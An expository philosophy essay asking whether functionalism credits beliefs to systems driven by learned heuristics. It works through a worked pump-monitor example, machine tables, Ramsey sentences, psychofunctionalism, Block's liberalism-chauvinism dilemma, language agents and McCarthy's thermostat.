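# Does functionalism attribute cognition to systems with only learned heuristics?

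## The question and its terms

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its role, meaning what causes it, which other mental states it affects and what behaviour it leads to. It does not matter what the state is made of. A belief could occur in a brain, a computer or some untried material, provided that a state there plays the role of a belief.

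Many systems respond sensibly to their surroundings only because they match inputs against rules they have learned. For example, a monitor on a factory pump may raise an alarm whenever heat and vibration occur together, because that combination preceded past breakdowns. The monitor may do this without containing anything that corresponds to a bearing, grease or wear. The question is whether functionalism attributes cognition to such a system, and whether it implies, for instance, that the monitor believes the pump is failing.

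Philosophers disagree because the general statement of functionalism does not specify how much a state must do to count as cognitive. Signs of failure cause the monitor's alarm state, which leads to action that suits a failing pump, as a belief would. But a human engineer's belief that a pump is failing also combines with desires, supports further conclusions and gives way to contrary evidence. A functionalist will attribute cognition to the monitor only if they do not require these further roles. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block called it "liberalism" when a theory ascribes mental properties to things that lack them, and "chauvinism" when it withholds them from things that have them. He argued that any version of functionalism that avoids liberalism falls into chauvinism.

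Behaviour alone is an unreliable guide to intelligence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an imitation psychiatrist that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in about two hundred lines of code. The program looked for key words that Weizenbaum had ranked, so a remark about a father who feared everybody drew a stock reply for "father" rather than one for "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block regards the program as wholly without intelligence, and few would disagree, but the reason matters because better rules would help if the fault is that longer conversations expose the program, but not if the fault is that it works by rules of that kind at all.

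There is the same uncertainty in recent work on language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have passed false-belief tests, which check whether a subject can keep track of another person's mistaken view, but that small changes to the material can make the same models answer wrongly. The book treats it as a further question whether the processes behind a pass deserve the names we use for human cognition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends reserving "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. That is sensible advice, but the roles still have to be specified, and most of the dispute is about how to do that.

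### Functionalism and behaviourism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes functionalism as the thesis that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. It illustrates the thesis with a deliberately simple theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Any creature with a state that meets these conditions would be in pain, whatever the state is made of.

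Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, uses "carburettor" as an example of a word for a role. Whatever mixes petrol with air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber is a carburettor. The ignition chamber has a role too, so one cannot specify the carburettor's role without specifying the others. Mental states work the same way on this view. As a first sketch, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes beliefs as states that perception or inference from other beliefs produces, and that interact with desires to produce behaviour. Functionalists disagree about whether the full list of relations should come from the table of an abstract machine, the commonplaces of everyday talk, or scientific psychology, and the choice matters a good deal for a simple monitor.

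The general thesis implies multiple realisation, the claim that physically different states can be the same mental state. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used this claim against the theory that mental states are brain states. A brain-state theorist must find a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share whenever they are in pain, and must do the same for every other psychological state. The theory would be false if even one psychological word, such as "hungry", clearly applied to both a mammal and an octopus while the physical states behind it differed. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a case, though he did not claim to have proved it. A functionalist therefore cannot rule out cognition in the pump monitor merely because it is made of silicon and wire.

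Behaviourism is an older and more permissive view, on which having a mind is a matter of actual and potential behaviour alone. To say that Amelia is thirsty is to say that she would drink if someone offered her water, other things being equal. But the behaviourist cannot spell out "other things being equal" without mentioning other mental states, which the theory was meant to do without. Block gives the example of a person who wants an ice-cream cone. She will reach for it only if she knows what it is and has no stronger conflicting wish, such as to lose weight. Putnam added the case of perfect actors, who feel pain but have none of the dispositions that usually go with it.

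Functionalists treat mental states as real causes of behaviour, whereas behaviourists saw them only as summaries of what a person would do. Functionalists also define each mental state partly by its relations to other mental states.

Block points out that the old objections to behaviourism have less force when the behaviourism is about intelligence. Someone can feign pain perfectly, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could feign intelligence perfectly in every conversation it might ever have, since anything that good at pretending would seem to be intelligent. Block nevertheless defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Psychologism does not require the processing to be human. If we met Martians who traded with us and contributed to our journals, it would be crude chauvinism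 to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms turned out to be quite different from ours. Block claims that some ways of producing the right behaviour disqualify it from being intelligent, and he argues for this with the example of a machine that looks up all its answers.

### Two kinds of functionalism

Functionalists disagree about whether a mind needs internal workings like those of a human brain or only outputs that depend on inputs in a comparable way. Michael Pelczar takes the second view in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026), which contains unusually explicit statements of both positions.

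According to *input-output functionalism*, systems whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way have the same mental properties, if any, and systems with similar dependences have similar minds. According to *mainstream functionalism*, systems with the same overall functional organisation have the same mental properties, but a system's outputs could depend on its inputs exactly as a thinking being's do and the system could still have no mind, because it lacks the right internal organisation. On both views, these relations hold at least as a matter of natural law, and some defenders make stronger claims.

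Pelczar imagines a robot whose brain is an artificial network. Given the same incoming signals as your brain, the network produces the same outgoing ones, but by different internal steps. If you believe that voles are mammals, an input-output functionalist will say that the robot believes it too. A mainstream functionalist will deny this, or at least doubt it, until she knows more about those steps.

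In contrasting functionalism with behaviourism, Block takes functionalism to require that a system have internal states with the right causal relations to one another. Sentences of the form "It will emit O given I" could all be true of a system that had no desires. By that standard, input-output functionalism moves some way back towards behaviourism. Pelczar distinguishes the two by where they draw the boundary. The behaviourist looks at what a body is disposed to do, while the input-output functionalist looks at the surfaces where a brain exchanges signals with the body. The difference is considerable for people, but it almost disappears for a monitor that has three input wires, one output wire and little that could be called a body.

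Pelczar's main argument for the input-output view is causal. He argues that beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour and dispositions from which we infer a mind, and that in a brain the input-output features are primarily responsible. He concludes that our cognitive features are input-output features. A mainstream functionalist can reply that beliefs are inner features that sustain the input-output features. Pelczar accepts that his argument leaves room for this reply if there are good reasons to think that particular inner features are necessary, but he thinks the reasons given fail.

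People who build computer models of the mind are divided in a related way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) separates "functional" models, which are meant only to be equivalent to some human faculty, from "structural" ones, whose architecture and processes must correspond much more closely to those of the natural system. The required correspondence can be more or less close, and a mainstream functionalist need not require as close a match as a scientist who wants to model the human mind in particular.

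### Cognition apart from consciousness

The question about the monitor concerns cognition (belief, desire, knowledge and intelligence), not conscious experience. Pelczar separates the two by imagining your zombie twin, a physical duplicate of you that has no conscious experience. Your cognitive properties are the mental properties you share with the twin, such as believing that a tiger is near and knowing how to elude it. The twin lacks your experiences, such as the feeling of fear or the way orange and black stripes look to you.

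Most theories of belief allow a system to have beliefs without conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) survey a range of theories in *AI Wellbeing* and find few that require a belief to come with a conscious state. They also argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their inner workings were the kind that generate experience. Some philosophers disagree, including Eric Schwitzgebel, whose account of belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his account, a being with the right behaviour and transitions of thought but no experience would be a borderline believer. A monitor without experience could therefore be at best a borderline case on a theory like his. On the other theories, certainty that the monitor feels nothing would leave open whether it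 has beliefs.

Definitions of cognition can settle the question too early. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, the neurologist Melanie Boly (2026) maintains that consciousness and cognition need different types of explanation. For her purposes, she defines human cognition as the neuronal computations that make purposeful behaviour possible. This is harmless as an account of people, but if extended to everything, it would rule out the monitor because it has no neurons. A functionalist would want to remove the word "neuronal" and examine the rest of the definition.

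### Heuristics, learned rules and monitors

*Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) broadly defines a heuristic as a simple but useful method for solving problems, making decisions or discovering things. A heuristic typically saves effort by ignoring some of the information or searching only some of the possible solutions. Mathematicians and computer scientists have mostly used the word for a procedure that one should follow when a full search would take too long, while psychologists have also used it to describe what people and animals do. For example, a person who has heard of only one of two cities, and guesses that it is the larger one for that reason, is using the recognition heuristic.

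Some psychologists treat heuristics as cognitive by definition. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define them as "efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information." That is reasonable for research on human judgement, but it would make a pump monitor cognitive merely through its wording, just as replacing "cognitive" with "neuronal" would make it non-cognitive. A neutral definition has to leave out "cognitive". Here, a *learned heuristic* is a rule that a system acquires from experience, that maps a cue to a response and works often enough, and that does not derive the response from a model of the situation.

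Heuristics can be more accurate than more complex methods. Hertwig and Pachur report a comparison of methods on 19 real data sets, with problems such as judging which of two cities has more homelessness. When the training data covered only two objects, the most accurate method was tallying, a heuristic that counts the cues for and against each option and weights them equally. With three to ten objects, the best method was take-the-best, a heuristic that goes through the cues in order of reliability and stops at the first that separates the options. Linear regression and naive Bayes, which calculates a probability from all the cues, did worse on these small samples, presumably because two to ten cases are too few to estimate their weights. So we cannot tell from a system's accuracy whether it calculated probabilities or merely counted cues.

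The word "learned" describes a rule's history. An engineer could type into one monitor the numbers that another had arrived at through training, and the two would work identically. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement, an individual is in pain at a given time if a state plays the pain role at that time. On such a formula, how the state came about makes no difference. The ability to keep learning, however, is part of how the system works now. Putnam suggested that an organism capable of pain must have something like an inductive logic, meaning that it can "learn from experience". A monitor whose makers fixed its rule after training would fail that requirement, even though it learned to do everything it does.

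A *monitor*, finally, is a system that checks incoming signals and changes its output when a condition holds. The signals may come from the world, as with a smoke alarm, or from another process. Psychologists call a person's monitoring and control of her own thinking metacognition. Even very simple monitors can make important decisions. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, discuss a decision tree that sorts incoming heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the patient is older than 62.5, no matter by how much. The procedure may end after the first question, and it never weighs or adds up the answers.

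### The pump monitor

The pump monitor also has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Heat (*h*) is 1 if the bearing housing is hot. Vibration (*v*) is 1 if the pump shakes more than it should. Recent maintenance (*m*) is 1 if a mechanic has serviced the pump in the last few days, which makes a failing bearing much less likely. The only output is an alarm. Imagine three builds of the monitor that all draw on the same plant's records of past pumps and are fixed after training.

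Build A is a lookup table, which stores a response for every possible input. Its three yes-or-no inputs allow eight combinations, so the table has eight rows. Training filled each row with "alarm" if most past pumps with that combination were failing, and with "silent" otherwise.

Build B is a learned rule with weights. It raises the alarm if 2*h* + 2*v* − 3*m* is at least 3. Training adjusted the weights and the threshold until the alarms agreed with the records. The rule closely resembles tallying. A plain tally that adds one point each for heat and vibration, subtracts one for maintenance, and raises the alarm at two would produce the same alarms.

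Build C estimates the probability that the bearing is failing and raises the alarm if the result is above 0.5. It starts from prior odds of 1 to 99, one failing pump for every 99 sound ones. It then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each input, which is how many times as often that reading occurs with failing pumps as with sound ones. The ratio for both heat and vibration is 20 if present and 0.5 if absent. For maintenance it is 0.05 if present and 1.1 if absent. (The heat ratios mean that about 51 per cent of failing pumps run hot, compared with 2.6 per cent of sound ones.) Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the inputs are independent of one another among failing pumps and also among sound ones, which the example assumes.

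With heat, vibration and no maintenance, the odds become

(1/99) × 20 × 20 × 1.1 = 440/99 ≈ 4.44,

and odds of 4.44 to 1 are a probability of 4.44/5.44, or about 0.82. If a mechanic has just serviced the pump, the last factor is 0.05 in place of 1.1, the odds fall to 20/99 and the probability to about 0.17. The full set of cases is as follows.

| *h* | *v* | *m* | Build A: stored response | Build B: 2*h* + 2*v* − 3*m* | Build C: probability of failure |
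|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | silent | −3 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | silent | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | −1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | silent | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | −1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **alarm** | **4** | **0.82** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | silent | 1 | 0.17 |

All three builds raise the alarm in only one case, and it is the same case for each. Someone who could only set the inputs and listen for the alarm could not tell which build was in the box. An input-output functionalist must therefore give all three the same verdict. A mainstream functionalist may distinguish between them but does not have to.

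The differences appear when conditions change. Suppose the plant switches to a poorer make of bearing, and the prior odds of failure rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 10. Once someone enters the new figure, build C raises the alarm in four cases: heat alone, vibration alone, and both together with or without maintenance. Build A needs new entries in three of its rows to match build C. Build B needs only its threshold lowered from 3 to 1, but no part of B links the threshold to how often bearings fail, so someone has to find the new value by trial or further training.

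Even so, C is more like B than it looks. Taking logarithms turns C's multiplications into additions, so its whole procedure is equivalent to raising the alarm if 3.69*h* + 3.69*v* − 3.09*m* is greater than 5.89. This rule has the same form as B's, with less convenient numbers. A mainstream functionalist who wants to attribute cognition to C but not B has to explain why it matters that C calculates a probability of failure before raising the alarm. It is also debatable whether C's few ratios are a model of the pump or only a more elaborate heuristic.

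When the alarm sounds, which of the three builds, if any, believes that the pump is failing? Each is in some state that might be a candidate for a belief. A has selected the seventh row, B has a sum of 4, and C has a probability of 0.82. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether the states that guide action are outright beliefs or degrees of confidence, and only C has a number that looks like a degree of confidence. The alarm can also be false. By C's figures, about 18 in 100 pumps that run hot and shake without recent maintenance have nothing wrong with their bearings.

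## What each functional definition says about a learned-rule monitor

Whether any state of the pump monitor counts as a belief depends on whether functionalists define the role of belief using machine tables, common sense or scientific psychology.

### Machine tables

A machine table lists a finite number of states, inputs and outputs, and gives the output and next state for every combination of state and input. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for a dime (ten cents) and also takes nickels (five cents). In state S1, a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and moves it to S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. The simplest version of machine-table functionalism holds that each of a person's mental states is a state in some much larger table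 of this kind. Block adds that no functionalist would claim a Coke machine desires anything, even though one could label S1 the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel.

The pump monitor is simpler still. Its output depends only on the current readings, so a table with one state describes all three builds. The monitor is in that state whether or not the alarm is sounding, so no state in the table could be the belief that the pump is failing. If the plant changed the monitor to sound the alarm only after two warning readings in a row, the table would need two states.

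| Reading | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and vibration, no recent maintenance | Stay silent, go to S2 | Sound the alarm, stay in S2 |
| Any other combination | Stay silent, stay in S1 | Stay silent, go to S1 |

Anything that has S2's role in this table is S2, whether it is a charge on a capacitor or a clerk's pencil mark. S2 resembles a suspicion that the pump is failing, because a warning reading produces it, a normal reading removes it, and it brings the monitor closer to sounding the alarm.

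Having table states does not distinguish things with minds from things without them. Putnam, who proposed the machine-table version, accepted that everything is a probabilistic automaton (a machine whose table gives only the probabilities of the next state and the output) under some description. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, credit Putnam with the example of a "null" machine, which has one state and stays in it. A stone realises that machine if we count nothing that happens to the stone as a change of state. Block and Fodor also point out that once an organism is dead, some machine could reproduce the complete list of its inputs and outputs. We learn nothing about minds from either fact. On their reading, a defender of the theory has to claim that each creature with a mind has a unique best description, and that its psychological states correspond to the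 states in that description's table.

It is hard to say which description of the monitor is best. Suppose builds B and C take their readings one at a time, in the order heat, vibration, maintenance. B starts with a sum of 0, which is 0 or 2 after the heat reading and 0, 2 or 4 after the vibration reading. The maintenance reading then determines the output, and B starts again. C starts with odds of 1/99, which move to one of two values after the heat reading and one of three after the vibration reading. Both builds have six states, with the same transitions and outputs. A table identifies its states only by their relations to one another and to inputs and outputs, so B and C realise the same table. The table does not record that C's numbers are odds of failure and B's are only scores. C's probability of 0.82 also does not make it a probabilistic automaton in any interesting sense, because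 C always sounds the alarm at 0.82.

For pain, Putnam required more than a machine table. The machine also needed something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, the ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its own body, with signals that rank low on the preference function. A preference function seems just as reasonable a requirement for belief, since beliefs guide action only in something that favours some outcomes over others. Builds A and B have nothing that ranks outcomes, and C has at most a trace of a ranking in its threshold. Only these extra requirements would exclude a simple monitor, and Putnam admitted that he had left them vague.

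Another problem with identifying beliefs with table states is that a machine is in only one table state at a time, while a person believes and wants many things at once. Block and Fodor also object that the theory has no plausible way to separate standing states, such as beliefs and desires, from passing ones, such as sensations and thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most functionalists now define mental states differently because table states are states of the whole system.

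### Ramsey sentences

Analytic functionalists, such as the philosophers David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong, use common knowledge to specify the role of a mental state. Lewis would include only platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Platitudes about belief mention desire, and vice versa, so a definition of either seems circular.

Lewis's solution builds on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. To form a Ramsey sentence, one joins all the platitudes into a single sentence, replaces each mental word with a variable, keeps the words for stimuli and behaviour, and asserts that there are states related in this way. Block applies the method to the deliberately silly theory that pin pricks cause pain, that pain causes worry and loud noises, and that worry causes brow wrinkling. On this theory, once variables replace "pain" and "worry", to be in pain is to be in a state that pin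 pricks cause and that causes both loud noises and another state, which in turn causes brow wrinkling.

An equally crude theory of belief and desire, for someone in charge of the pump, might have four clauses:

1. Heat and vibration without recent maintenance cause the belief that the pump is failing.
2. This belief and the desire to give warning together cause the alarm.
3. News that bearings fail more often strengthens the belief but not the desire.
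4. News that false alarms cost more weakens the desire but not the belief.

With *x* in place of the belief and *y* in place of the desire, the Ramsey sentence is:

∃*x*∃*y* (heat and vibration without recent maintenance cause *x*, & *x* and *y* together cause the alarm, & news of weaker bearings strengthens *x* but not *y*, & news of costlier false alarms weakens *y* but not *x*).

The symbols at the front mean "there are states *x* and *y* such that". A system believes that the pump is failing if it has two states that fit the whole sentence and is in *x*. The method avoids circularity by defining belief and desire in one step. Armstrong, whom Block quotes, held that such concepts "must be introduced together or not at all."

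In build B, the obvious candidates for *x* and *y* are the sum of 4 and the threshold of 3, if we treat a lower threshold as a stronger desire to give warning. Heat and vibration produce the sum, and the sum and the threshold together produce the alarm, so B satisfies clauses 1 and 2. It fails the others. B has no input for news that the bearings are poorer or that false alarms have become too expensive. Engineers would normally respond to either by adjusting the threshold, lowering it to 1 for poorer bearings or raising it above 4 if false alarms became too expensive. The sum would stay at 4 in both cases, so nothing in B grows stronger when bearings get worse, as a belief that the pump is failing should.

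Build C does better on clause 3. Its candidates are the probability of 0.82 and the threshold of 0.5. When the prior odds of failure rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 10, the probability rises to 0.98 and the threshold stays at 0.5, as the clause requires. Whether C satisfies clause 4 depends on how it sets the threshold.

### When false alarms become expensive

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a false alarm and a missed failure cost the same. Let *p* be the probability of failure, and let a missed failure cost 1 and a false alarm cost *F*. Sounding the alarm is a mistake only if the pump is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p*. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

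*p* > *F*/(*F* + 1).

With equal costs, *F* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose that C contains this formula, and that a false alarm becomes ten times as costly as a missed failure, perhaps because each one now stops a production line. The threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. At a probability of 0.82, an alarm now has an expected cost of about 1.84 and silence has an expected cost of 0.82, so C falls silent. It needs no retraining, and it still gives the pump a probability of failure of 0.82. B goes on sounding the alarm until someone retrains it or works out a new threshold. (Since 0.82 is the highest probability in C's table, C is now silent in all eight cases, and the plant might as well switch it off until it can afford better sensors.)

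The test matters because a belief should be able to serve different desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker, who describes a belief as a tendency to do what would fulfil one's desires, "whatever they are", if that belief and one's others were true. B's sum of 4 leads to an alarm whether or not an alarm is worth having, whereas C's probability can lead to an alarm or to silence, depending on the cost.

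C passes only because its makers included the formula. If they had fixed the number at 0.5, someone would have to change it to 0.91 by hand, much as they would have to adjust B. But they could calculate C's new number from the two costs without looking at any pumps. B's engineers would have to go back to the records, because B's score does not indicate how likely a failure is.

Poorer bearings and costlier false alarms can also cancel each other out. If the prior odds of failure rise to 1 in 10 and a false alarm costs ten times as much as a missed failure, C's probability for heat and vibration without maintenance is 0.98, which is above the threshold of 0.91. The next highest probability, for heat and vibration despite recent maintenance, is 0.67. C therefore sounds the alarm only in the same case as before, although both its probability and its threshold have changed. In the additive version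 of C's rule, the higher cost raises the threshold of 5.89 by 2.30 and the poorer bearings lower it by 2.29. A system that stored only the resulting threshold could not distinguish a plant with good bearings and cheap false alarms from one with bad bearings and expensive false alarms.

An input-output functionalist can reply that none of this requires us to examine the monitor's internal workings. If the cost of a false alarm affects what the monitor does, that cost is an input. Once we give both builds a fourth wire that carries it, C responds to it and B does not, so their outputs no longer depend on their inputs in the same way. The builds seemed to deserve the same verdict earlier only because we had omitted this input.

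This is a good reply, but it also shows that a single change in cost proves little. If the fourth wire carries only a yes or no, B could learn to treat expense as another cue and subtract 2 from its sum whenever false alarms are expensive. Its sum for heat and vibration would then fall from 4 to 2, below the threshold of 3, and it would stay silent just as C does. Finding out whether a system has anything like a separate belief and desire would require varying the cost over a wide range, changing the quality of the bearings, and preferably adding a second output. For example, C could also order a spare bearing whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.5. Raising the cost of false alarms would then silence the alarm without affecting the orders, while using poorer bearings would affect both.

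A learned rule might still match C in all of these tests. If it did so by adding terms, it would need one quantity that summed up the evidence about the pump and another for how bad a false alarm would be. It would then be hard to say what C had that the rule lacked. A mainstream functionalist who prefers C to the original B should therefore do so because C separates the two quantities, not because one of them is a probability. An enormous lookup table could also match C without separating them, and an input-output functionalist like Pelczar would have to treat it as C's equal.

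### How much of common sense is enough?

C satisfies all four clauses, but the clauses are far too few to define belief. Block makes the same point about pain. He says it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states that fit a toy theory of pain, and that the machine would feel nothing. A fuller theory of belief would also have to cover inference and changes of mind. C only compares a number with a threshold and infers nothing from the fact that the pump is probably failing.

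But requiring every platitude would be too strict. Some platitudes are false, so Lewis required only that most of them hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal for creatures unlike us, on which a state can be a belief if it approximately realises the theory, or realises a part that is especially relevant to belief. This would count animals that cannot form our more elaborate thoughts as having beliefs, and it might count a more capable descendant of C. But nobody has said precisely how close the approximation must be or which part is relevant, so an analytic functionalist can only say that C is nearer to having a belief than B is.

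Block also questions whether a Ramsey sentence can define a mental state. If we define pain as the cause of worry and worry as the effect of pain, it does not follow that pain is just the cause of something, or that worry is just the effect of something. Similarly, one could accept that the four clauses are true of a human engineer but deny that every pair of states that fits the Ramsey sentence is a belief and a desire.

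Many philosophers also think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. If we moved C to a ventilation fan that sent it exactly the same signals, its internal states would be the same, but it would be odd to say that it believed the pump was failing. Functionalists can respond by including objects such as pumps in the description of the inputs, or by claiming to define only what the two cases have in common. On the second option, C's internal organisation could establish at most that it has some belief or other.

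### Psychofunctionalism

Psychofunctionalists define a mental state by the role it has in scientific psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a psychologist who explains forgetting by the decay of "memory traces", which stress or emotion affects in distinctive ways. Any process that plays the role the theory gives to trace decay is trace decay, whatever it is made of. A psychofunctionalist theory could distinguish depression from sadness even where common sense could not, and it could drop states for which there is no scientific evidence.

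Under psychofunctionalism, the verdict on the monitor then depends on how human cognition works. If engineers judge bearings by combining probabilities and costs, C resembles them more closely than B does. But if they tally cues, as research on heuristics suggests people sometimes do, B is the closer match, and C's more elaborate calculation counts against it. Psychofunctionalism therefore doesn't guarantee that C is the more cognitive of the two.

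But resembling people in one kind of judgement is not enough for having a belief. Block counts a system as a realisation of human psychology only if every psychological theory true of us is also true of it. Any monitor with three inputs falls far short of this, because psychology also covers memory, attention, language and much else. A psychofunctionalist could say that B carries out the same process as a person who tallies cues but deny that it gives B a belief.

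The usual argument for psychofunctionalism is that we learn the nature of things from the science that studies them, and psychology describes mental states by their causal relations. Block replies that the same reasoning fails in physics. Protons and antiprotons have mirror-image roles in physical theory, so a definition by role alone would make them the same kind of particle, even though they annihilate each other. He accepts that psychofunctionalists can treat mental states as a special case, but they then give up the general argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the worry that if psychology turned out to differ greatly from common sense, its definitions might no longer be about belief.

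### Liberalism and chauvinism

Block thinks the trouble with these definitions is systematic: loose ones lead to liberalism (too many minds) and tight ones to chauvinism (too few).

Block's best-known example of liberalism is a body like yours with a group of little men in its head. Each man follows one instruction from a machine table that describes you. For instance, when the card on the wall reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they realise your table, so a machine-table functionalist has to say that the whole system has your mental states. Block then replaces the little men with a billion people linked by radio and finds the conclusion just as absurd.

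But his doubts here are mainly about conscious experience. He thinks that if the little men carried out the basic operations of human psychology, there would be good reason to say that the system had beliefs and memories. He also argues that belief depends on functional organisation in a way that experience may not. We can imagine two people who function alike even though one sees red where the other sees green, but it is much harder to imagine this if one believes *p* and denies *q* while the other believes *q* and denies *p*. So the little men are not a strong reason to deny cognition to a system with simple parts.

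Block's argument that psychofunctionalism is chauvinist applies directly to cognition. The Martians who trade with us and write for our journals might use more memory and less computation than we do, or reason from more axioms with fewer rules, or the reverse. Builds A and C also differ mainly in how much they rely on memory rather than computation. If such a difference does not disqualify a Martian from having beliefs, a functionalist needs some other reason to say that A is less of a believer than C.

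Block grants that a universal psychology covering every creature with a mind would solve the problem if it were possible. But we would first have to decide, at least roughly, which creatures belong in its domain, and whether the monitor belongs there is the question at issue. He expects that even a successful universal psychology would leave the mental status of many possible organisms indeterminate.

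The dilemma returns when we describe inputs and outputs. Suppose we identify the monitor's inputs only by number, and say that the output comes on when the first two inputs are on and the third is off. That description also fits a garden light that comes on when it is dark and someone moves, unless the owner has disabled it. A functionalist would then have to treat the light and the monitor alike. Block's example is the economy of Bolivia, which a wealthy sheik manipulates until its financial states, inputs and outputs are related to one another in the same way as the sheik's own mental states, inputs and outputs. Block takes it as given that the economy would not have a mind.

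If we specify heat and vibration instead, we exclude the garden light, but we also exclude an engineer who listens for a squeal. Block doubts that any description is specific enough to exclude cases like the light and general enough to include cases like the engineer. He may be right, but his argument relies on cases where he expects everyone to agree, such as Bolivia's economy and the friendly Martians, and there is no comparable agreement about C. Some psychofunctionalists also accept the charge of chauvinism and say that only psychologically similar creatures should count as having the same mental states.

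### Language agents and the bare monitor

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several of these definitions to language agents, which are programs that combine a large language model (a network trained to produce text) with software for storing observations and making plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes as sentences in a memory file. The language model selects the important and relevant memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which later events can change. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

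Most of the theories Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider support attributing beliefs and desires to the agents. If having beliefs means being disposed to act and reason in the right ways, the agents have them. Interpretationism says that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. The agents meet this test too, because the goal of holding a party explains conversations that would otherwise seem unrelated. Jerry Fodor's account requires states that have meaning, have causal powers and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the agents' memories meet all three conditions. They think Putnam's machine-table functionalism is compatible with the agents having beliefs. They think Lewis's functionalism implies more or less directly that the agents do, since their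 designers meant the stored sentences to work as the platitudes of everyday psychology say beliefs and desires work. A psychofunctionalist may disagree because the agents are built so differently from people.

The argument from Lewis's version is slightly hasty, because the designers' intentions do not guarantee that a sentence in a file plays the role of a desire. One could check this with a counterpart of the changed-cost test, by changing the agent's goal from a party to a quiet evening and leaving its memories unchanged. The agent should then use what it remembers about its neighbours to avoid them. If it kept sending invitations, the sentence would not be playing the role of a desire.

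Almost all of these theories give much less support for attributing beliefs and desires to a bare monitor. It has no separate store of goals, and its readings lead to only one action. An interpretationist like Daniel Dennett requires that talk of beliefs explain a system better than treating it as an artefact does, and anyone with the table of eight cases can already predict the monitor perfectly. The same requirement is central to the debate about thermostats. C's probability may have meaning and causal powers, as Fodor requires, but few generalisations about belief and desire are true of it. On a spectrum of behavioural complexity, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place simple sensors near microbes, language agents near adult humans, and self-driving cars considerably further from adult humans than language agents. They do not say where on the spectrum belief begins, and they expect theories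 to disagree about the simpler systems. They also note that Stalnaker's account could attribute beliefs to a simple program that learns from rewards, if it responds to changes in its environment in ways that promote its goals.

They also require that a system's behavior not be explained by someone else's thoughts about that behavior, which matters when a person adjusts the monitor. A marionette might behave in arbitrarily complex ways, but we would not credit it with beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. Similarly, when false alarms become expensive and an engineer retrains B to stay silent, her thoughts about the alarm explain its silence. Someone can enter a new cost into C without thinking about the alarm. On an ordinary day, however, nobody is thinking about what either monitor will do next, so the condition does not rule out B any more than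 it rules out C.

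## Thermostats and the least a belief requires

A thermostat is even simpler than the pump monitor, since it has only one sensor. The computer scientist John McCarthy nevertheless argued that it has beliefs, and philosophers have since used his example to work out how little a belief requires.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) sets out when we should describe a machine in mental terms. Ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us to understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or to repair or improve it.

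McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He gave it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. It also does not understand the concept of "too cold", since those are our words for one of its states.

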